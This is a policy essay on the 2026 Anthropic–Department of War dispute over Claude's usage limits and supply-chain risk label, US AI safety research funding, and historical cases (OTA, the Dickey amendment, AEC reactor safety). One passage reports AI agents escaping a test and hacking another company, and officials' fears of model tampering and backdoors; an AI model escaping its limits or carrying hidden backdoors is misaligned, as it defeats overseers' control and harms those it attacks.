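Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. Defense and intelligence agencies began using its model, Claude, in 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

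In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining limits but kept those two. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in all the department's AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

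Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal label followed on March 3. On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

Government officials saw the dispute as a question of who commands the military. They argued that the department already had to obey the law and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful operations. According to WFMD, department spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception.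 He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and warned that a hostile company could tamper with a model the department couldn't see inside.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of the case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but thinks a military that depends on a supplier needs to know in advance that the supplier will allow lawful uses.

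Amodei replied that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers didn't foresee when they wrote existing law. He told the department that Anthropic didn't object to the operation Michael mentioned, and offered help in moving to another supplier. The company also showed that it can't see, change or switch off a model running on the department's systems, so the two limits were only promises in a contract.

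| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A defense purchasing law that began in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27, 2026 | For the department, 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |
| Main reason | Officials were punishing a critic and had no evidence of likely sabotage | The department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to block some uses |
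| Practical effect | Blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Lets the department remove Claude and keep it out of defense work |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes, and the appeals court dealt with the department's own supply chain. But the judges disagreed about whether Anthropic's conduct was a reason to fear sabotage. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court had refused in April to suspend the label, partly because it didn't want to manage the military's suppliers during an active conflict.

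Lin found evidence to the contrary. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were discussing how the government could use Mythos, Anthropic's powerful new model. A defender could reply that governments often bargain with suppliers they don't fully trust, and that accepting the terms would have removed the risk. But this defense makes the label look more like a bargaining tool than a finding about sabotage.

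The department kept moving away from Claude while the cases continued. In September it expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

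Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress had a different kind of threat in mind when it passed the law. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction, although they come from the same court.

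A department that drops a supplier over its terms is making an ordinary purchasing decision, even if the terms concern safety. Ordering every contractor to cut ties with the company is a penalty, which is much stronger evidence of hostility. Other developers will have noticed that putting safety limits in a government contract can lead to such a penalty. This matters in a country with few binding rules on frontier models, where companies set most limits themselves.

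### Testing the case for opposition

The argument for the administration's stance is older than the administration. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praised Vance's speech as a defense of "permissionless innovation". This is the view that people should be free to build new technology without first proving it safe, and that governments should deal with harms as they appear. Its supporters can accept that AI may cause harm but expect officials to be bad at predicting which harms will matter.

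Vance also warned in Paris that large companies may ask for safety rules in order to keep out smaller ones. This is Stigler's argument about regulation, and it is partly persuasive, since a startup can't spread the cost of compliance over billions of dollars in sales. The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 is evidence against it. That bill would have applied only to the largest developers and a narrow class of advanced models, so it should not have threatened small firms. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the big AI companies, describes how much of the industry fought it anyway. OpenAI opposed the bill, Anthropic first opposed it and then gave it hedged support, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Companies that expected the bill to protect them from competition would have had little reason to fight it. The worry makes more sense for a law like Colorado's, which also covers many ordinary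 businesses that use AI.

The fear of losing to China grew after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model good enough to cause record losses in the chipmaker Nvidia's stock. In a race that close, a rule that delayed American models for months could matter. Most of the disputed state safety rules require paperwork and disclosure, which take much less time. Chinese developers also face rules, including a security assessment before they launch a public chatbot, though it mostly covers what the chatbot says.

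The White House's own order also gives reason to doubt the claim that state laws were holding the industry back, because in it officials boasted of trillions of dollars in investment during the same period. Investment might have been even higher without the laws, but nobody has shown by how much. In the Anthropic dispute, the government gave up a model that its own defense secretary had praised. Officials could argue, perhaps correctly, that a tool with limits is less useful in a war, but they were putting control ahead of capability.

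The charge that safety claims are speculative is weaker now than when Vance spoke. Fears of AI catastrophe then rested mostly on argument and laboratory tests, and a politician could reasonably ask for more evidence before restricting a valuable industry. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked another company. Anthropic had already held back Mythos because of its hacking skills. Neither event shows that AI will cause a catastrophe, but together they show that agents can get around their limits and that models can break into computer networks.

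The government's lawyers also relied on a fear that safety researchers share. Michael's memo described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned that they could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" in court in May. If these concerns are a good reason to keep one company's model out of military systems, they are also a reason to fund research on what happens inside every company's models.

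### Opposition to rules and support for research

The administration did promise to pay for some of that research, and its proposals were close to what many AI safety researchers would have asked for. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House acknowledged that even developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular answer. The plan called for a program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, with help from the US center and the National Science Foundation. It also proposed a hackathon for academics to look for flaws in AI systems. The same plan has a section called "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation".

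The White House gave no cost for the program, and only Congress could appropriate money for it. The closest follow-up in the budget is $5 million for research and published evaluations in the US center's 2027 request, which Congress hadn't approved by early December 2026. Agencies don't usually separate interpretability or control from their other AI research, so it is hard to tell whether spending on them has risen or fallen since the plan.

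Science funding as a whole was under much more pressure. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by more than half, and Congress cut it by about 3%. The 2027 request for NIST also proposed deep cuts, with an increase only for AI. Officials were therefore protecting AI from the wider cuts they sought in research budgets. University safety researchers could still lose funding, because they depend on general science grants to train students and pay staff.

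Some research faced direct hostility. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began canceling grants on misinformation and diversity. That same month, according to Kraus, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. In the Action Plan, the White House recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk. Kraus thinks these fights partly explain why many Republicans hear the word "safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy. Researchers studying biased hiring software had much more to fear from this government than those studying whether a model can help make a virus.

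Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests looking for safety work that also serves a goal the government already has. Testing models, for example, shows officials what AI can do, which is useful for economic policy and defense as well as safety. The US center survived in roughly this way, with a new name and a focus on cyberattacks and weapons. Loss of control is harder to fit into a government's existing goals, but NIST still included it in its October guidance on training incidents.

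## How the US Congress closed its technology office and curbed gun injury research

In 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had advised it on science and technology for 23 years. A year later Congress moved to curb gun injury research at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Together the two programs cost about $25 million a year, so neither decision saved much money. But OTA has never reopened, and the CDC largely avoided studying guns for two decades.

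### How OTA worked

Before the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) existed, Congress got much of its technical advice from people who wanted it to fund their work. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if a program went ahead. Congress created OTA in 1972 to have experts of its own.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, six senators and six representatives sat on OTA's board, with equal numbers from each party. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could end the term sooner. Committee chairs could request studies, including on behalf of a committee's senior minority member. The board could also order studies, and the director could start one after consulting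 the board. OTA's staff could demand information from federal agencies. They set out options for Congress without recommending any.

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, so it also hired many contractors. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

### Why the new majority closed it

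Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised a smaller government. They wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's own $2.4 billion budget, according to the physics organization AIP, and closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) provided about 11% of that. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the main aim was to give the new majority "moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere in government".

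Representative Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill in the House, argued that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated the work of the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and Congress's auditors at GAO, though he admitted that it had "done a good job". Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat, had also complained of duplication in 1979. In *The OTA Legacy*, the office's staff replied that GAO mainly evaluated existing programs and CRS provided quick information, while OTA did deeper technical analysis.

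One proposed compromise would have cut 50 of the Office of Technology Assessment's 190 jobs and about a third of its budget, then moved the rest into the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the two bodies worked so differently that a merger would substantially harm CRS. This objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that they did the same job. Congress didn't make the transfer.

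Critics had a better case when they complained that OTA was slow. A report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said too many arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA partly made up for this with briefings and testimony.

The Foundation for American Innovation credits OTA's work with large savings, including $368 million from a study of the Social Security Administration's computer plans. That saving alone would have paid for nearly 17 years of OTA at its 1995 budget. It is hard to know how much of this money Congress would have saved without OTA, but cost was clearly a weak reason to close the office.

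### The missile defense reports

The most serious charge against OTA was political bias. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles. The next year OTA published a skeptical study by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the program and of disclosing sensitive information. Experts from the missile defense program and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory also questioned the study's accuracy.

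OTA's director asked three outside analysts to review the study. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defense too. In 1988, Senator Jesse Helms still called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted." Rush Holt, a physicist who served in Congress, later defended OTA, saying it had found that the technology wouldn't work as claimed and had said so.

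In the same paper, Heritage had praised OTA's independence and quality controls. It worried most about work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. This criticism was useful because the board, though balanced, couldn't vouch for studies it hadn't seen.

The missile defense reports probably contributed only indirectly to the closure. They were years old by 1995, and Packard argued instead that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere. The reports did more lasting harm to OTA's chances of revival. According to a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, the most significant reason Republicans opposed bringing it back was the belief that it was biased.

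### What replaced OTA, and the attempts to revive it

Congress first turned to the National Academies, whose volunteer experts write reports for the government. Congressional requests rose from about 22 in a typical two-year Congress to 59 in 1997–98, then fell back. An Academies study took 18 months on average, and arranging the contract often took another six to nine months, so the Academies were no faster than OTA.

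GAO began with a small pilot project in 2002 on identifying travelers by their fingerprints and other physical traits. By April 2020, it had published only 16 technology assessments. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it set up a larger science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff. This made Packard's argument that GAO could do this work much more convincing, but only after more than 20 years.

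Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could restart OTA by appropriating money, but it has repeatedly refused. In 2016 the House voted 223 to 179 against spending $2.5 million on a revival. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final law included no money for OTA.

The latest attempt is a bill that Representative Mark Takano, a Democrat, introduced in late October 2026 with Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the bill to put the US center into law. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS. These terms respond to the old complaints about slowness and duplication. But the bill doesn't specify funding, and Congress had only about two months to pass it.

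The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group that supports a new technology office, argues that Congress shouldn't have to learn about a technology from the people selling it. In *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), the group stresses that the office will also need members of Congress who bring it questions early and keep coming back.

### The 1996 amendment on gun research

By the early 1990s, public health researchers were finding that a gun in the home increased the risk of homicide there. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, accused them of bias. Opponents of gun control tried to abolish the CDC's injury center, according to Congressional Digest. When that failed, they settled for restricting its funds.

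The restriction is named after Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican who called himself a "point man" for the NRA. It barred the CDC from using its injury prevention funds "to advocate or promote gun control". Schwartz (2019) explains in *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* that Congress also told the CDC to spend $2.6 million on traumatic brain injuries, exactly the amount the agency had reportedly spent on gun research the year before.

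Dickey said that the CDC's recommendations on guns showed "an emotional antigun agenda" and amounted to political advocacy at public expense. Some researchers made remarks that critics could easily use. Hutchison (2026), in *CDC Restores Study Acknowledging Self-Defense Gun Use Buried During Biden Era*, quotes Deborah Prothrow-Stith, a Harvard public health professor in the 1990s, as saying, "I hate guns and cannot imagine why anybody would want to own one." A scientist with that view can still collect sound data, but a gun owner has reason to want someone else to check it.

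Critics also object to a more recent CDC decision. Hutchison reports that the agency took down information on defensive gun use during the Biden administration after gun control groups lobbied against it. The CDC restored the information in August 2026. Estimates of defensive gun use range from 60,000 to 2.5 million a year, a roughly 40-fold difference on a question that matters a great deal to gun owners. Better research would help settle the question, which is a reason to fund more of it, with reviewers both sides accept.

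### Why a rule that allowed research stopped most of it

The amendment didn't forbid research. Even the instruction about brain injuries wasn't legally binding, according to Schwartz, because Congress had put it in a report accompanying the law. CDC officials told GAO they had understood the amendment as a ban on advocacy, not science. They cut back anyway because they had lost the money and had learned they could lose more if the research continued.

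The amendment didn't define advocacy, so a hostile member of Congress could see a study finding that guns make homes more dangerous as promotion of gun control, even if its author saw it as ordinary science. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury center at the time, told Good Morning America that the amendment had "a real chilling effect" and discouraged individual researchers. Federal employees also risk a fine or up to two years in prison if they willfully spend money on something Congress hasn't funded. The CDC could have asked GAO for an advance ruling on a doubtful study, but that wouldn't have stopped Congress from cutting its next budget.

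The threat could work even if officials thought Congress was unlikely to carry it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head of a $40 million center believes funding a $300,000 gun study adds a 1% chance that Congress will close the center. The expected loss is $400,000, more than the cost of the study. A cautious official will probably fund a study of falls instead. Under a clear ban, officials would at least have known what they could safely do.

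NIH's experience suggests that the restriction's wording mattered less than the lost money and the threat behind it. Congress extended the restriction to NIH and the rest of the health department from 2011, but NIH told GAO that it didn't find the restriction so limiting, and it kept funding work on violence, including firearm safety. NIH is much larger than the CDC's injury center, and Congress hadn't cut its budget by the amount NIH spent on gun research.

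OTA's closure may have made other advisers cautious too, though there is less evidence for this. In 2004 a Senate committee told GAO to take on only technology assessments that leaders of both chambers supported. A study skeptical of a weapon the president favored would struggle to get that support. However, small budgets alone could explain most of GAO's low output.

The same kind of caution seems to have spread since 2025. Salmon (2026), in *Documenting the Trump administration assault on public health research*, describes a review of 244 sources that found researchers "anticipating possible sanctions and adjusting their behavior". The review's organizers set out to document political interference, so they may have given exceptions less attention. Trump's order against state AI laws could deter states in a similar way, since it threatens their grants without settling which laws are too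 "onerous".

### What happened to the research, and how the money returned

In a 2017 study in *JAMA*, David Stark and Nigam Shah compared gun violence with other leading causes of death in the United States. Gun violence received only 1.6% of the federal research funding they expected based on its death toll, and researchers published 4.5% of the expected number of papers on it. The study can't show how much of this gap the amendment caused. The field was already small in 1996, when the CDC spent only $2.6 million on it. Congress's Joint Economic Committee blamed the shortage of funding "in large part" on the amendment, and the CDC's explanation to GAO supports at least part of that claim.

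Clearer instructions alone did little. In January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School, President Barack Obama directed the CDC to study gun violence. Congress refused the $10 million he requested, and the agency hesitated. In 2018 Congress acknowledged in a statement that the CDC had the authority to do such research, but researchers told PolitiFact that this fell short of repealing the old restriction. By then Dickey had publicly changed his mind and urged Congress to fund the research.

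Congress resumed funding gun injury research in the fiscal 2020 budget, giving the CDC and NIH a combined $25 million. KFF Health News' *Congress To Fund Gun Violence Research For The First Time Since 1990s* (2019) includes an Associated Press report that described the deal as ending a two-decade freeze. The agencies have since funded dozens of projects, though the Dickey amendment is still in force.

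### The money and the staff since 2025

Congress has kept the money for gun injury research so far, but the Trump administration has cut much of the staff who worked with it. Layoffs in 2025 removed about three-quarters of the CDC's violence prevention division, according to an estimate reported by CALÓ News. *CDC layoffs cripple national injury and overdose tracking* (Moura, 2025) reports that only about 250 of the CDC injury center's 700 employees remained by October. The White House budget office also froze the center's gun research money for part of the year and released it in August. The NRA, which reported the first layoffs in *No Fooling* (2025), called the center "anti-gun".

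For fiscal 2026, the House proposed no money for firearm research, according to Giffords (2025), a gun control group. The final agreement, which the Senate Appropriations Committee published, kept funding at $12.5 million each for the CDC and NIH. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee again proposed to end all of this funding, according to Giffords' *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2026). Giffords blames campaign donations from the gun industry. In its summary of the *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the committee defends its cuts in general as a way to "right-size Washington's bloated bureaucracy". The House's fiscal 2026 proposal didn't survive negotiations with the Senate, so this one may not either.

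### What protected and exposed each body

OTA's balanced board was a good answer to charges of bias, but the House didn't formally appoint its members to the board in 1995, so the senators ran it alone during OTA's last months. OTA also served committee chairs more than ordinary members, and the Democrats who had chaired the committees had just lost those posts. Few voters had heard of OTA. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, adds that OTA's neutrality made it harder to defend, because the office looked like just another source of information.

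A separate budget also made OTA easy to eliminate in one vote. The 1972 law authorized the office but couldn't guarantee it any money. The US center would have the same weakness even if Obernolte's bill passed.

Gun research was part of a larger injury center, so officials had a strong reason to avoid trouble that could hurt the center's other programs. But the center survived, so Congress had somewhere to send the money when it changed its mind. The research now has a named budget line, which stops the CDC from quietly spending the money on something else but gives opponents an obvious target. It also has far more organized support than OTA had in 1995, with 410 medical, public health and research groups asking Congress to continue the funding for 2027. Their support can help protect the funding, but the CDC still needs enough staff to choose good studies and oversee them.

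## The US Atomic Energy Commission and reactor safety research

Congress had no technical advisers of its own during the Second World War, when it paid for the atomic bomb mostly without knowing what it was buying. The Manhattan Project, the army program that built the bomb, had cost about $2.2 billion by the first test in July 1945, or around $37 billion in today's money, according to Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*

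At first, officials funded the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had given the army for other purposes. In 1944 they asked for $800 million, and congressional leaders hid it in a spending bill under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a reporter who investigated the episode, says that only seven or eight of the 531 members of Congress knew about it.

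*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes how this worked from the War Department's side. In February 1945 Robert Patterson, the department's second-in-command, told a House subcommittee in a closed session that the project had spent $1.2 billion and needed more, then declined to answer several questions. Nobody on the subcommittee objected. The department had already refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman visit one of the sites.

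Representative Albert Engel was harder to put off, and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson suggested showing him a rough breakdown of the project's spending on items such as land, housing and roads. With those figures, Engel could have checked whether the army had overpaid for a road, but not whether the factory it served was worth building.

Congress relied on the reputations of a few men, especially General George Marshall, who asked House leaders in person for the bomb's funding. The bomb worked, and wartime secrecy had good reasons behind it, but it kept Congress out more effectively than it kept out Soviet spies. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that officials investigated more than 1,500 leaks, and describes the project as a template for later secret programs that told Congress as little as possible.

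### One commission with two jobs

In 1946 Congress handed the Manhattan Project to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and gave the government a monopoly on nuclear technology. Whole categories of nuclear information became secret from the moment anyone produced them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how officials used these rules against scientists who criticized nuclear policy. The scientists' lawyers often couldn't see the evidence in their clients' cases.

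Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies in 1954. It told the AEC to encourage a nuclear power industry and protect the public from its hazards, while the agency continued to make nuclear weapons. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, calls these roles "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Walker was the official historian of the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work, so he had full access to the records but also some reason to see the old arrangement as a mistake.

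Officials wanted nuclear power mostly because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead, not because the country urgently needed the electricity. One commissioner spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". Power companies were less eager, because the plants would be expensive and an accident could ruin a company. The AEC therefore offered them free research and free use of nuclear fuel for seven years, and tried not to scare them off with rules. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new industry.

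Congress supervised the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes it as one of the most powerful committees Congress has ever had. It handled every bill on atomic energy, the rest of Congress usually approved what it recommended, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Its members stayed long enough to learn the subject, and many people would now like legislators to do the same with AI.

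The Joint Committee's members mostly wanted more reactors, sooner. In 1956 its Democrats tried to make the AEC build six experimental power plants itself, because they thought private industry was too slow. The committee's oversight was the "police patrol" kind, done by well-informed people, and much of it pushed the AEC to go faster. No other committee had jurisdiction, so members of Congress who worried about safety had nowhere else in Congress to raise their concerns.

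The first serious test of the arrangement came the same year, when a group of utilities applied to build a reactor called Fermi 1 on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, and engineers had much less experience with breeders than with water-cooled reactors. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to say the reactor would be safe there.

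The AEC kept the advisers' report from the Joint Committee and the governor of Michigan, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that supports nuclear energy. It then issued a conditional construction permit for Fermi 1, reasoning that engineers could settle the open questions during construction. In 1966 something blocked the flow of coolant and part of the reactor's fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

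### The accident study and its unpublished update

In 1957 the AEC published a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of the worst accident researchers could imagine at a power reactor. They estimated that it could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, but considered it extremely unlikely. Companies wouldn't build plants with that much liability, and private insurers wouldn't cover it. Congress responded that year by capping what the industry would have to pay and promising public money for damage beyond the companies' private insurance.

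By the mid-1960s manufacturers were designing reactors several times larger than the one in the study. Brookhaven's scientists repeated the calculation in 1964 and 1965. They assumed a reactor close to a big city, a failure of the cooling system and the worst possible weather, and estimated as many as 45,000 deaths. The AEC told the Joint Committee in general terms that an accident at a larger plant could do more harm, but it didn't publish the new figures. It released them in 1973, after critics demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act.

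The AEC's worry about publishing the update was reasonable, because the researchers had no good way to estimate how likely the worst case was, and newspapers would have printed the estimate of 45,000 deaths without the caveats. But the AEC had published the 1957 study despite the same weakness. The main difference was that the update's numbers were worse, and by 1973 the public had reason to ask what else the AEC was withholding.

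### The safety test that kept slipping

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless an emergency system quickly supplies more. The design of every big new plant included such a system, but nobody had tested one at anything like full scale.

In 1963 engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho started a $19.4 million project to find out what would happen if a reactor lost its coolant. They planned to build a small reactor called LOFT (for "loss of fluid test"), break a coolant pipe on purpose, withhold the emergency water and watch the fuel melt. They expected to run the test in the winter of 1968. *The Shaw Effect* (2024), an official history from Idaho National Laboratory, explains why they didn't.

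Some of the delay was nobody's fault, because manufacturers switched to a different metal for their fuel rods and the engineers had to redesign the test. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development from late 1964, caused much of the rest. Shaw had worked on the navy's nuclear submarines and insisted on the navy's standards for parts and paperwork. He stopped work on LOFT when it was about 10% complete, and construction halted entirely from May 1968 to October 1970.

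Shaw's position had some merit. At another Idaho reactor, workers had installed the drive units for all sixteen control cylinders backwards, and a safety test with faulty parts could produce worthless data. He also thought it made more sense to prevent a meltdown with reliable equipment than to spend millions studying one. Idaho's engineers replied that a short experiment in an empty desert didn't need parts fit for a submarine. The engineers had the better argument about timing, because the AEC was licensing large plants in the meantime.

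The AEC's regulators needed the results because they were reluctant to let utilities build near cities while the emergency systems were untested. But they controlled no research budget, so they had to ask Shaw's side of the agency, which was responsible for helping the industry grow. Idaho National Laboratory reports that officials held back money for LOFT that Congress had already appropriated.

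Shaw's priority was the breeder, a reactor that makes its own fuel, which seemed the obvious answer to the uranium shortage that experts expected. *And the Idaho Boost*, another chapter of the same Idaho National Laboratory history, mentions that the AEC canceled an earlier breeder project, which Congress had authorized, because it no longer fit the plan. Rofer (2015) writes in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* that from about 1968 Shaw's division put all its resources into one type of breeder and cut safety research at the national laboratories. Cheryl Rofer worked at Los Alamos in the reactor division, which the AEC shut down during this period.

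The evidence that Shaw took LOFT's money for the breeder is weaker. The Idaho history says only that "some people thought" so, and gives no amount. It also describes other safety work that continued, including computer models and a smaller test rig, so "cut back" is a safer description than "abandoned". But the breeder clearly had priority, and the regulators did not get the answers they had asked for.

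### Emergency cooling on trial

The smaller rig, Semiscale, used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. In tests between November 1970 and March 1971, steam pressure in the pipes kept any of the emergency water from reaching the core. Officials in Washington reasonably doubted that they could learn much about a full-sized plant from such a small device, but they had no larger test to compare it with. In 1971 the AEC imposed stricter interim rules on emergency cooling, effective immediately.

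Critics thought the new rules were still too weak. The AEC opened hearings on them in January 1972, probably expecting to finish within weeks, but the hearings lasted until July 1973, with about six months of actual sessions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT in 1969, questioned the AEC's witnesses at length, and engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they also had doubts. In December 1973 the AEC tightened the rules again, lowering the maximum allowed temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

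Two years of argument changed the temperature limit by only a hundred degrees. The hearings had a greater effect on the AEC's reputation, which suffered because they showed that the agency had presented a disputed question as settled. Relations inside the agency were also bad. In 1972 Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, wrote that Idaho scientists would meet him only in secret, at night, on a back street.

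Alvin Weinberg's removal became the best-known sign of this. Weinberg had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory since 1955 and held an early patent on the water-cooled reactor, so it was hard to call him an opponent of nuclear power. In 1972 he learned he would lose his job. He later recalled that Representative Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee had told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave the field.

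Nuclear Green (2010), a blog by a childhood friend of Weinberg's son, blames Weinberg's removal on a clique around Holifield that included Shaw. The blog is partisan, but Holifield's remark, if Weinberg remembered it correctly, supports this account. Safety probably wasn't the only reason. Weinberg also wanted the AEC to develop a different kind of breeder from Shaw's, and a manager can remove a subordinate over strategy without meaning to silence him about danger. But Weinberg's colleagues would have found it hard to tell why he was removed, so anyone with doubts about emergency cooling had a new reason to keep quiet.

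### Whether the industry had captured the AEC

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts with what the public interest required, which is unusually clear in this case. The AEC should have tested emergency cooling before it licensed dozens of large plants that depended on it, and its own regulators thought so at the time. Policy also moved in the industry's favor, since manufacturers kept selling reactors while the cooling test was delayed.

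The evidence that the industry brought this about on purpose is much weaker. In the Idaho history, the delays come from Shaw, quarrels inside the AEC and suppliers who couldn't meet his standards, and no company is shown asking for them. The breeder program also wasn't an obvious favor to General Electric and Westinghouse, whose main business was water-cooled reactors. Shaw, the commissioners and the Joint Committee did resist safety costs that might hurt the young industry, but Congress had ordered them to help it.

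Promoting nuclear power was one of the AEC's purposes from 1954, so "capture" is not quite the right word for most of this history. An industry captures a regulator by turning it away from its purpose. The AEC's case may be more worrying because, even without corruption, decent officials who believed in nuclear power could treat every safety question as a detail that engineers would solve later.

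### The insiders' defense

Defenders of the AEC could argue that only insiders knew enough to judge reactor safety, which was largely true in the 1950s, partly because the law had made the information secret. The chairman of the AEC's safety advisers told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a risk was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". Insiders also found the cooling problem, and the public critics of 1972 relied heavily on documents and advice from people inside the laboratories.

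That last point also counts against the defense. The insiders had the knowledge, but they disagreed with each other, and the agency's managers decided whose view the public heard. Outsiders needed a hearing where the AEC had to answer questions from someone it couldn't fire, but they didn't need to know more than the AEC did.

The other defense is the safety record. The navy's reactors and the first civilian power plant had run for about a decade without serious trouble, and no accident at an American power reactor had killed a member of the public. But an experimental reactor in Idaho partly melted in 1955, and another killed three operators in 1961. More importantly, the good record came from small plants, while utilities were ordering 1,000-megawatt reactors, far larger than any the AEC had built as a demonstration.

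LOFT ran its first test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, ten years late, and the core stayed cooler than the computer models had predicted. The cooling systems may well have been better than the critics feared, and the AEC's optimism was closer to right than the Semiscale tests had suggested. But the AEC had licensed the plants without knowing that, and earlier tests might have prevented the dispute that helped bring about its abolition.

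### How public attention led to the split

For most of the 1950s hardly anyone outside the industry paid attention to reactor safety. Walker writes that this changed in the 1960s, as plants multiplied and environmentalism grew. By 1969 a popular book was warning that one accident could kill hundreds of thousands of Americans. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC was failing to consider the environmental effects of new plants as the law required.

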